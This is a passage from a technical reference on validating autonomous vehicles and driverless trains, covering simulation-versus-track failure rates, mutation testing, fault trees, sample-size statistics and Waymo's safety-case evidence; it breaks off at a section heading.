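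On the undisturbed track, all the networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars' positions on the road did. The physical car drove less smoothly and made more corrections. Possible reasons are noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels moving, which the simulator did not include.

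To provoke failures, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images during driving. They used 19 kinds of disturbance at five strengths, plus adversarial patterns, which are small changes calculated to push the steering to one side. This gave 642 one-lap runs, half in each setting. These are the failures for the three networks together:

| Change to the images | Runs in each setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical track |
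|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 32 | 22 |

Excluding the adversarial patterns, the failure rates were close, at 69% in simulation and 72% on the track. But the failures were worse on the track, where the car left the road without recovering in 191 of 285 runs, compared with 152 in simulation. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation were also much more dangerous on the track, so a developer who relied on the simulator would underestimate the danger.

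Adversarial patterns had the opposite effect. With them, the Chauffeur network failed in 8 of 12 runs in simulation and in none on the track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that simulated images are easier to attack because they are cleaner and more predictable.

Part of the gap may come from training. Each car used networks trained on images from its own setting, so the two cars never ran exactly the same network. Each disturbance was also tested only once per network and setting, so chance may have affected some of the smaller differences. The tests used a toy car at walking pace without traffic, and the gap could be larger or smaller for a real car on a road.

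Stocco and colleagues also propose a way to reduce physical testing. Of the tests that pass in simulation, developers would physically repeat only those in which the network's uncertainty was above the median. They report that this halves the number of physical tests. A median cutoff will always select about half the tests, so the method should be judged by how many physical failures it misses.

### Failures that no car could avoid

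A search can also produce collisions that no driver could prevent. In Tuncali and colleagues' main 2019 scenario, the pedestrian is directly in front of the car when it is 1.4 seconds away. At the highest speed tested, 30 metres per second, the car is then 42 metres from the pedestrian, but it needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Unless it starts braking earlier, it can avoid the pedestrian only by steering, or if the pedestrian leaves its path in time.

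Tuncali and colleagues warn that "never hit anything" is too strict when the search controls the other road users, because the search can drive them into the car. Their rule about poor detection is meant to help by counting only collisions that follow a sensor failure. In the array tests, however, the rule excluded no collisions. The same number of runs, 67, broke each of the two rules, and a run can break the poor-detection rule only by ending in a collision, so every collision followed a period of poor detection.

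That does not prove that poor detection caused every collision. Replaying each one with perfect detection would test this, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet using the aircraft's true position. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the cause is the controller or the scenario.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, developed a method for finding whole groups of such tests. They call a failure spurious if it comes from an invalid or unrealistic input instead of a fault in the system. Their method has three steps:

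1. It runs an initial set of simulations and trains several fast models to predict the score of a new test.
2. It generates more tests. If the prediction is clearly a pass or a fail, even allowing for the model's error, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise it runs the simulation and uses the result to improve the models.
3. It learns simple if-then rules that describe the failing tests, and an expert decides which rules describe spurious failures.

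In one example, an autopilot had to bring an aircraft to a set altitude within 500 seconds. The method produced the rule that the test fails if the pilot keeps the nose well down and the throttle low for the first 300 seconds. According to its handbook, the aircraft cannot climb under these conditions, so the failures did not reveal a fault in the autopilot. In the pedestrian scenario, a similar rule might combine a high speed with the pedestrian's late appearance.

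On average, 72% of the tests that the rules predicted would fail did fail, and the rules identified 88% of all failures. Because more than a quarter of the predicted failures were wrong, developers should not delete tests based on a rule alone. A spurious failure can also indicate a missing safeguard. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the nose-down rule to protect against pilot error.

Other failures are artefacts of the simulated images. In Ul Haq and colleagues' comparison, whenever Chauffeur's results on real and simulated images disagreed, its error was larger on the simulated ones. A search would therefore tend to report too many failures for this network. Developers can run the same check on their own network before they trust a simulator, and repeat a sample of failures on a test track. They should repeat some of the passes too, because the brightness results show that a simulator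 can also hide failures. (The authorities that approve driverless cars make their own demands on the credibility of simulations.)

A collision can be possible but extremely unlikely. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, therefore gives the search a higher reward for more likely events.

### One failure found many times

The 67 collisions in the array tests may have only a few causes. Tuncali and colleagues did not group them by cause, so the number is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the car has.

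In his doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of a scenario and a learned component's behaviour. A detector that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian may do no harm if the car stops for both, while another error in the same place could be fatal. Sharifi counts two results as distinct only if they are more than a set distance apart. By this measure, his method did better than a genetic algorithm and random search on a simulated car.

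A distance threshold prevents a search from counting near-copies of one collision as separate failures, but it does not identify causes. If a detector misses white vans both on a motorway and in a car park, the search counts two failures because the scenarios differ by more than the threshold, even though the cause is the same. Engineers still have to find out why each run failed, for example by changing one factor at a time.

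### Flaky simulations

Some simulators give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, names as causes rounding errors, the timing of computer processes and the setup of the game engine. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the system.

Flakiness affects a search more than a single test, because a search runs many simulations and reports the worst. If 1 run in 200 fails only because of a glitch, a search with 500 simulations has a 92% chance of reporting at least one false failure. Flakiness can also hide a real failure. A scenario that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row.

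Testers should therefore rerun every test that failed or narrowly passed, and record how often each one fails. They should not dismiss a failure because it appears in only two of ten runs. A failure caused by a lost camera frame could also happen on the road, but one caused by the simulator's own scheduling probably could not.

Reruns take a lot of computing time, and Jodat (2026) tries to reduce the need for them in the thesis *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*. She uses genetic programming and other methods to learn test validators, her term for readable conditions on a test's inputs that predict whether it will pass or fail. She ran the same set of tests ten times, compared the validators across the ten sets of results, and reports that flakiness had very little effect on their accuracy.

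A validator can flag a result that doesn't fit the pattern, so that testers rerun only that one. But a rare, genuine failure also doesn't fit the pattern, so testers should use the validator to decide what to rerun and never to dismiss a collision.

### Planting faults to test the tests

When a search stops finding failures, the developer needs to know whether the car is good or the tests are weak. Mutation testing addresses this by planting faults on purpose. Testers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and run the tests on all of them. A test kills a mutant if its result differs from the result on the original program. The mutation score is

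killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to its behaviour. If x is never zero, for example, replacing "x > 0" with "x ≥ 0" has no effect, and no test can kill the mutant. No general method can identify all equivalent mutants.

The braking rule from the beginning of this reference brakes if the gap is short and either the gap is closing or the car ahead is braking. One mutant of this rule omits the condition about the car ahead. It survives the two tests that achieved branch coverage, because they give the same results on it as on the original. The test in which the car ahead brakes before the gap has begun to shrink kills it. A mutation score shows whether the tests would detect an error in a piece of code, whereas coverage shows only that they ran it.

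Researchers have also made mutants of neural networks by changing weights, removing neurons or altering the training data. Shin argues that this is not enough for a driving system, because many accidents arise from interactions between modules, and proposes planting faults in the messages they exchange. A mutant might delete a pedestrian from the detector's output between seconds 2 and 3 of a run, or shift the position of another car. Engineers would derive these faults from a hazard analysis that identifies unsafe control actions and their possible causes.

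Shin counts a mutant as weakly killed by a test if the fault changes the steering, throttle or brakes but the car stays safe, and as strongly killed if the fault makes the car break a safety rule it would otherwise have kept. If no test even weakly kills a mutant, Shin treats it as equivalent to the original system. An adequate set of tests must strongly kill all other mutants.

For example, a mutant could hide a pedestrian from SMIRK for the first second of an approach. The braking distances worked out earlier imply that a test at 70 km/h on a dry road would kill this mutant only weakly, while a test at 90 km/h on a wet road would kill it strongly. A test set with only dry roads and low speeds would leave the mutant alive, and the developer would know which kind of scenario to add.

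Some mutants may be impossible to kill strongly. Shifting another car's position by one centimetre might change the throttle slightly in every run without ever causing a collision, so the tests would never be adequate by Shin's rule. A flaky simulator makes this worse, because the steering can differ between two runs even without a planted fault. Shin suggests handling flakiness with repeated runs and statistical thresholds.

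Shin presents the June 2026 proposal as a vision paper and reports no experiments yet. The proposal relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which detect simple faults will also detect complex ones. Experiments support this for ordinary software, but Shin notes that researchers still have to test it for driving systems. He calls for an open catalogue of real faults in these systems, so that researchers can check whether tests that detect planted faults also detect real ones.

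## Driverless trains and a tolerable failure rate

A search through simulated scenarios can show that a system fails, but not how often. For some systems, such as the obstacle detector of a driverless freight train, the safety requirement is a limit on how often they may fail. Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles. On an open railway, a car may get stuck on a level crossing, and without a driver on board, the software has to detect it.

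*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses how such a detector might meet its target. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues set a tolerable hazard rate of less than 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to the second-highest of the railway's four safety integrity levels. They did not require the highest level because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They expect the official figure for driverless operation, which the European railway standards do not yet give, to be no stricter than theirs.

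### Thirty million hours, or 2.5 million obstacles

Showing this rate at 95% confidence takes 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a missed obstacle, according to the zero-failure formula. Running day and night, a single train would need about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 3.4 years if the software stayed unchanged.

The train would spend most of those hours on empty track. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that it meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day, or 1/12 times per hour. The share of these encounters that the detector may miss is therefore

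10⁻⁷ ÷ (1/12) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in 830,000. Thirty million hours contain 2.5 million encounters, and testers could show the detector 2.5 million obstacles without waiting for them to turn up. But these would have to be independent obstacles, not repeated frames of the same few. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore build the required rate out of parts that are individually much less reliable.

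### Two channels and a fault tree

The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel recognises obstacles with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and reports a fault if the channels disagree for long.

The analysis begins with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A module can miss an obstacle mainly because the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or because both channels fail at the same time. Gleirscher and colleagues require the highest integrity level for the module's software, so they assume that it contains no remaining programming errors. The other possible causes are hardware faults and a channel's systematic failure to recognise some obstacles.

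To study these unrecognised obstacles, they divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other while the network's output stays the same. Slowly darkening a picture of a lorry might stay within one class. Turning the lorry into a fallen tree might lead through images that the network classifies as clear track, so the two would belong to different classes. Finding the classes requires approximating the network by smooth functions and using differential geometry to follow the paths along which its output stays constant. For the conventional channel, a class is the set of images for which the program follows the same path.

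An obstacle that the network misses falls outside all of these classes. The next step is to test how common such obstacles could be.

### Collecting every class of image

The test is based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a set. Here the cards are the classes, and each packet is a random draw from a large database of obstacle images. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws needed to see every class is

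E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

Suppose a network has three classes, with 60% of obstacles in class A, 30% in B and 10% in C. The formula gives an average of 11 images, but many runs would take longer because C is rare. The tester needs 29 images for a 95% chance of seeing all three classes, because the chance that all 29 miss C is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and the other two classes hardly affect the result.

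Now suppose that a fourth type of obstacle makes up 1% of the total and the network always misses it. The known classes shrink to 59.4%, 29.7% and 9.9%. The tester needs 299 images for a 95% chance of seeing all four types. If 299 images all fall into the known classes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that missed obstacles make up less than 1% of those in the database. If many images fall outside those classes, the developers have to retrain the network, work out its new classes and start again.

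The zero-failure formula also gives 299 for a rate of 1%. The numbers agree because the rarest type determines the sample size, and here the network misses the rarest type. To rule out a missed type that makes up 1.2 in a million obstacles, the coupon test would also need 2.5 million images. Gleirscher and colleagues nevertheless present their method as a more promising alternative to estimating a tiny error rate directly, which takes a huge sample. The method's contribution is a coverage condition, which requires the images to include every known class before the test is complete. With a million equally common classes, meeting this condition alone would take 14 million images on average.

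### From 4% to four in a billion

The design depends on the two channels missing different obstacles. To check this, Gleirscher and colleagues use an algorithm that marks the pixels each classification depended on. They then apply a χ² test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, to the pixels marked for the two channels. If the test finds a relationship, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras at once, so the sensors have to recognise degraded images and stop the train.

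This tests for shared failures only indirectly. Even if the two channels rely on different pixels, one could miss a grey boulder at dusk because its edges are faint, and the other because the training data had few boulders. Two good detectors should also both use pixels that show the obstacle, so some relationship between their pixels is a good sign. Counting joint misses would be more direct. If each channel misses 400 of 10,000 independent obstacles, and the channels' misses are independent of each other, both should miss about 16 of the same obstacles. A count of 90 would refute that independence.

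A Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with rates of moving between them, then combines the faults that can occur as an image passes through sensing, recognition, transmission and voting. The miss rates of the two channels remain variables that engineers can fill in later. According to the published reports that Gleirscher and colleagues cite, both kinds of channel currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. They take 4% as an example, for which the model gives a miss rate of 0.0016 for the module. This is 0.04 × 0.04, because sensor and voter faults make almost no difference.

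With 1/12 encounters per hour, one module would miss an obstacle about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match their own inputs.) Either figure is hundreds of times too high. The final design therefore has three modules and another voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The hazard rate becomes

1/12 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

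almost 300 times lower than the limit.

A few thousand images would be enough to show that one channel misses about 4% of obstacles. The reduction from 4 in 100 to 4 in a billion comes entirely from multiplying six miss rates, so it depends on the assumption that all six channels fail independently.

### When the same images are hard for everyone

A small example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose that 5% of obstacles appear at dusk, when each channel misses 42% of them, and that each channel misses 2% of the rest. Every channel still misses 4% overall. Suppose also that the channels fail independently at dusk, and independently at other times. The chance that all six miss an obstacle is then about

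0.05 × 0.42⁶ = 0.00027,

and the hazard rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 200 times the limit. The channels have nothing in common in this example except that they all find dusk difficult.

The system meets the limit only if fewer than one obstacle in 830,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss. Showing this by testing alone would again take 2.5 million obstacles. A better argument needs a physical reason why the channels should fail on different obstacles. Adding radar and lidar, as Gleirscher and colleagues suggest, would provide such a reason because neither depends on daylight. Adding three more cameras with differently trained networks would provide a much weaker one.

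The other important assumption is that the image database covers the obstacles a train could meet. If it contains no images of fallen cable drums, for example, no number of random draws will reveal that the network misses them. The assumed frequency of obstacles matters less, since a tenfold increase would raise the calculated rate only to 3.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised one false alarm per 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

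Approval is also harder because EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues note this limit and would therefore rely on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, to assess errors left over from training.

Later work has developed this method more than it has tested its assumptions. Gleirscher and colleagues took their miss rates from the literature and did not try the independence test on real channels. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, from the Bremen group, treat the image classes and the statistical test in more detail in a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), but still require independent channels. They restrict the claim to freight and metro trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because nobody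 has published reliable failure rates for cameras on faster trains, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) discuss a version of the method that Peleska supplied to them, with results on MNIST's handwritten digits. They doubt that complex scenes would yield a manageable set of image classes, or that enough labelled images would be available. They also object that the method assumes the data are complete and representative, so it cannot detect an imbalance in them.

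### The right mix of tests

Wiesbrock's network for telling cats from dogs scored 94% or 86%, depending on which animal dominated the test set. In Germany there are about three dogs for every four cats. With the network's accuracy of 85% for dogs and 95% for cats, a random sample of German pets would give

3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

If the developer had promised 90%, the tester who used too many dogs would have rejected a network that met that figure. Combinatorial testing can also distort the mix, for example by including as many long-nosed cats as short-nosed ones when the two are not equally common.

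Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology is a formal list of the things that can occur in the operating domain, with their properties and relations. For a railway, it might include types of line, curves, signals, weather, vehicles and people. Dividing each property into ranges gives a set of cells, as in the grids used for aircraft. A PEON adds the probability of each cell.

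Nobody could write down the probability of every combination of weather, track and signal by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers enter the frequency of each property separately, for example from weather records, and describe how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Suppose that 40% of days are cold, 10% have snow, and snow never falls on a warm day:

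| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% |

If the algorithm treated temperature and snow as independent, 6% of the test cases would have warm snow. In this small table, the totals and the zero determine every other number. With more values, many tables would fit, so the algorithm chooses the one closest to a dependency the engineers have described, such as a curve of temperature over the day. The engineers can also add noise so that a typical pattern has exceptions.

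To create a test, a program randomly selects a cell according to its probability, picks exact values from the cell's ranges and passes them to a simulator. Wiesbrock would keep dividing cells until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but he concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

### When to stop

Because the cases follow the assumed frequencies, statistics can determine how many to run. Suppose that the failure rate must be below p₀ and the developers expect it to be p, which is half of p₀. Wiesbrock uses the formula

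n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the accepted chance of rejecting a system whose true failure rate is p, and β is the accepted chance of passing one whose true rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution, and both are 1.645 if α and β are 5%. For p₀ = 1% and p = 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,130 cases. Testing stops after that many cases, and the system passes if it has failed no more than about 22.

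The zero-failure test needs only 299 cases for the same limit, but a system with a failure rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of passing it. A system that is good enough will usually pass the larger test, which needs about ten times as many cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the larger test needs about 315,000 cases, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

### Rare situations that matter most

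A sample that matches how often situations occur in operation contains few rare ones, which may be the most dangerous. If one situation in 10,000 has a person on the track in fog, a sample of 3,130 has a 27% chance of including such a case. A combinatorial test set could guarantee at least one.

An overall average can also hide poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss a person in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the limit even though it misses people with dark skin twice as often as permitted. He therefore requires the limit to hold for each group, which means sampling each group separately.

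Stratified sampling extends this idea to rare conditions. Testers divide the domain into groups, called strata, choose how many cases to run in each, and then weight the results by how often each stratum occurs. In this invented example, they run 1,000 cases in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Share of operation | Failures in 1,000 cases | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
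| Clear day | 90% | 2 | 0.18% |
| Clear night | 9% | 10 | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 100 | 0.10% |

The weighted failure rate is 0.37%. Without weights it would be 3.7%, ten times too high. A proportional sample of 3,000 would have included only about 30 cases in fog, too few to measure the 10% failure rate there with any precision. Stratifying makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.11. That loss seems acceptable when a failure in fog could kill someone. The developer can also set a separate limit for fog.

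Weights also help when the assumed frequencies are wrong. If fog turns out to make up 3% of operation and clear days 88%, the failure rate in the example rises from 0.37% to 0.57%, and testers can calculate this without running new cases. Wiesbrock describes similar reweighting for existing test results, including those from combinatorial testing. Reweighting works only if the tests reached every cell that occurs with more than negligible probability, and testers have to recalculate the statistical confidence.

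Wrong frequencies are hard to notice, because a larger sample from the wrong distribution makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021), in *Testing ML-based Systems*, acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of an open environment and that developers have to choose examples by a "best guess". Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments. Rough frequencies may be good enough to estimate an average, but they are a weak basis for showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁷, because one forgotten combination of conditions can account for most of the failure rate. Developers can compare the model with field data, and should recalculate the failure rate over the whole range of plausible frequencies, not just the best guess.

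### A train that stopped for signals that weren't there

Redundancy can also make a system less safe if one part can overrule another. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, found an example in a simulation of a train moving through a small shunting yard. A neural network searched real images for signals, and a steering system determined whether the train could proceed. The team had modelled the steering system mathematically and proved it safe, assuming perfect perception.

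Two added safeguards, a checker and a shield, catch some of the network's errors. The checker, a small program based on conventional image processing, rejects a detected signal if it cannot find the expected features. It cannot recover a signal that the network missed, and *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) leaves missed signs to other measures. The shield uses a map of the yard to ignore detected signals where none should be, and stops the train if the network detects no signal where there should be one.

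Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination. In one variant, the checker did not check stop signals, so that it could not wrongly reject them.

| Shield | Signals checked | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 |
| No | All except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 |
| No | All | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 |
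| Yes | None | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 |
| Yes | All | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 |

Without safeguards, the train was safe but useless, because in every run the network detected a stop signal that did not exist and the train halted before it reached a real one. With the shield, which ignored such detections, the train travelled much further, but 17% of runs led to a dangerous situation.

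Adding the full checker to the shield removed every false detection but more than doubled the share of dangerous runs, to 37%. Gruteser and colleagues traced the increase to signals that switched back to stop after the network had correctly detected permission to proceed. If the checker wrongly rejected the detection of the stop signal, the shield no longer applied and the train could run past it. Leaving stop signals unchecked avoided most of the increase. The remaining difference between 80.4% and 82.8% is small enough to be due to chance.

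The freight-train design avoids this problem because either channel can report an obstacle on its own. In the shunting yard, a stop signal registered only if the network detected it and the checker accepted it. If the network misses 4% of stop signals and the checker rejects 10% of those the network detects, the train misses 13.6% of them. A checker that can reject warnings therefore needs its own limit on false rejections, and tests in which the signal changes as the train approaches.

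The 17% and 37% are not estimates for a real yard, because the simulation had a 25% chance at each step of changing something in the surroundings, such as a signal, and it picked each camera image at random from video frames that matched the current state instead of showing a continuous journey. Even 500 runs without a dangerous situation would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.6% per run, at 95% confidence.

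## Driverless taxis, road mileage and approval

The simulated shunting yard had a map and a handful of signals, but a driverless taxi works among people who jaywalk, double-park and wave each other through junctions, and nobody can list everything it will meet. It also has two kinds of safety requirement, and no single test covers both. Serious crashes must be rare, which only a large sample can show. The taxi must also follow traffic laws for particular situations, and it can break one of these without hitting anybody.

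### How far a fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, asked how many miles of driving would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. They used the zero-failure formula with US accident rates for 2013, and imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one, at 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars |
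|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A developer who expects some deaths and wants to estimate their rate to within 20% would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the cars' safety before sale by test driving alone.

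Commercial fleets have made the smaller figure, 275 million miles, easier to reach. For example, 3,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover that distance in 22 months. But the formula assumes that the system stays the same, and developers of driverless cars change their software often. If this fleet gets a new version every month, each version drives 12.5 million miles. If there are no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the version's death rate is 24 per 100 million miles, which is 22 times the human rate.

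Miles driven by older versions are still some evidence of a new version's safety if the developer can argue that the new version is no worse. Replaying recorded drives through both versions and looking for differences can support this argument. Replay works well until the new version brakes or turns differently. After that, the recording no longer shows how other road users would have responded, so a simulator has to supply their behaviour. The argument also fails if the new version has a larger operating domain, because miles on dry city streets provide little evidence of safety on motorways or in snow.

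### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards in systems that work as designed, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Each group calls for different work:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Test them, then improve the system or restrict its use | Keep them as tests for later versions |
| Unknown | Look for them with random tests, searches and driving on real roads | No action needed, but nobody can tell them apart in advance |

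The aim is to make hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, rare enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. A developer can count failures in the known scenarios. The unknown ones are harder to measure, but a statistical rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised can roughly estimate how often new types of encounter will occur. If engineers sort 200,000 recorded encounters into types and 60 types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about 60 in 200,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet with 500,000 encounters a day would meet about 150 such encounters daily. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it doesn't show how many of the new encounters are dangerous.

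ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to derive safety tests for automated driving systems. Engineers start with what makes driving difficult: poor perception, the behaviour of other traffic, or disturbances to the vehicle, such as a slippery road. They describe each scenario in general terms ("a car cuts in ahead"), use traffic data to find the range of speeds and gaps they can reasonably expect, and pick exact values for the tests. The standard covers motorways and similar limited-access roads, which involve far fewer manoeuvres than city streets.

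A further step is to decide which crashes the car should have avoided. The framework compares the car with a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, includes a model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and needs another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared. Suppose another car cuts in while the test car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The model driver closes the gap by

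10 × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + 10² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 21 metres

before the speeds match. (The 0.3 is half the time that braking takes to build up.) If the gap is 25 metres, the model driver avoids a crash, so a system that crashes has failed. If it is 15 metres, the model driver would crash too, and the rule excuses the system.

Unlike the simulated searches, this doesn't count a collision as a failure if no car could have avoided it. However, it also excuses some collisions that a machine could avoid. A car that braked fully at once would need only about 7 metres, so between 7 and 21 metres the system could do better than the model driver but isn't required to.

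### Making rare crashes frequent

Another response to the mileage problem is to make each test mile more informative. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) began with a statistical model of normal traffic based on recorded driving. In their test environment, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments a trained agent makes one of them do something dangerous more often than real drivers would. They then give each crash a smaller weight to correct for the extra danger.

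Suppose that a certain sudden cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and that the agent produces it in 1 of 10. Each resulting crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. If 10,000 test encounters lead to 50 such crashes, the estimated rate is

50 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 5 in a million encounters.

Ordinary testing would need about 200,000 encounters to see a single one.

The agent is difficult to train because in almost every second of driving, nothing it does could cause a crash. It learns nothing from these seconds, and they add noise to the learning. Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined the remaining critical moments, which is what "dense" refers to. They then tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, with simulated vehicles added around it. Their method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.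 With that speedup, 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

That arithmetic is only an illustration, because the experiments measured crashes, not deaths. It also depends on the traffic model. If the cut-in really happens in 3 of 10,000 encounters, the true rate in the example is three times the estimate. The car also received the simulated vehicles as data, so its cameras did not have to recognise them.

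### Waymo's reference driver

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and has published more about its safety evidence than most of its competitors. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how the company tests its driving system's responses to other road users' mistakes. Waymo takes scenarios from human crash records, its own driving and experts' knowledge of what can go wrong, and runs them on a closed track or in simulation.

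The comparison uses NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. NIEON's response time depends on how the situation develops. It responds later to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane than to one that swerves, because the drift takes longer to surprise a driver. No human is this attentive all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

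Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) applied the same comparison to reconstructed fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They put each driver in the place of the road user who had to respond to somebody else's error:

| Simulated driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's system | 75% | 93% |

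The set of crashes was small, so the difference between 62.5% and 75% is only a few crashes. More importantly, these tests begin after another road user has made a mistake. They measure how well the taxi responds to danger but not how often it causes danger, for example by stopping where nobody expects it to.

Waymo judges groups of scenarios by their combined results, so the taxi may do worse than NIEON in some individual scenarios. This is reasonable if each scenario has a realistic weight. Otherwise, good results in many easy cut-ins could hide poor results with children who run out from behind parked cars, just as an average hid poor results for the construction worker in SMIRK's tests.

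### A safety case without fixed limits

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to combine such evidence into an argument for safety, called a safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including hazards that past projects overlooked. An independent assessor checks the argument. After release, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim in the case. If the case claims that the taxi brakes hard for a false obstacle less than once per 10,000 miles, the indicator is the actual rate of such braking. UL 4600 doesn't set a required mileage or a maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose limits and defend them.

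*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers faults in the hardware and software, the behavioural layer covers how the taxi drives, and the operational layer covers everything else about running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Each layer has its own acceptance criteria, which Waymo checks before a release and again as it gathers data from the road, because estimates made before the release may be wrong.

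Combining these types of evidence answers the objection that miles alone can't prove safety, since each type covers something the others miss. But Waymo has published only the structure of its safety case. Outsiders can read what it measures, but for many criteria they cannot see the limit or the result.

### Crashes over 56.7 million miles

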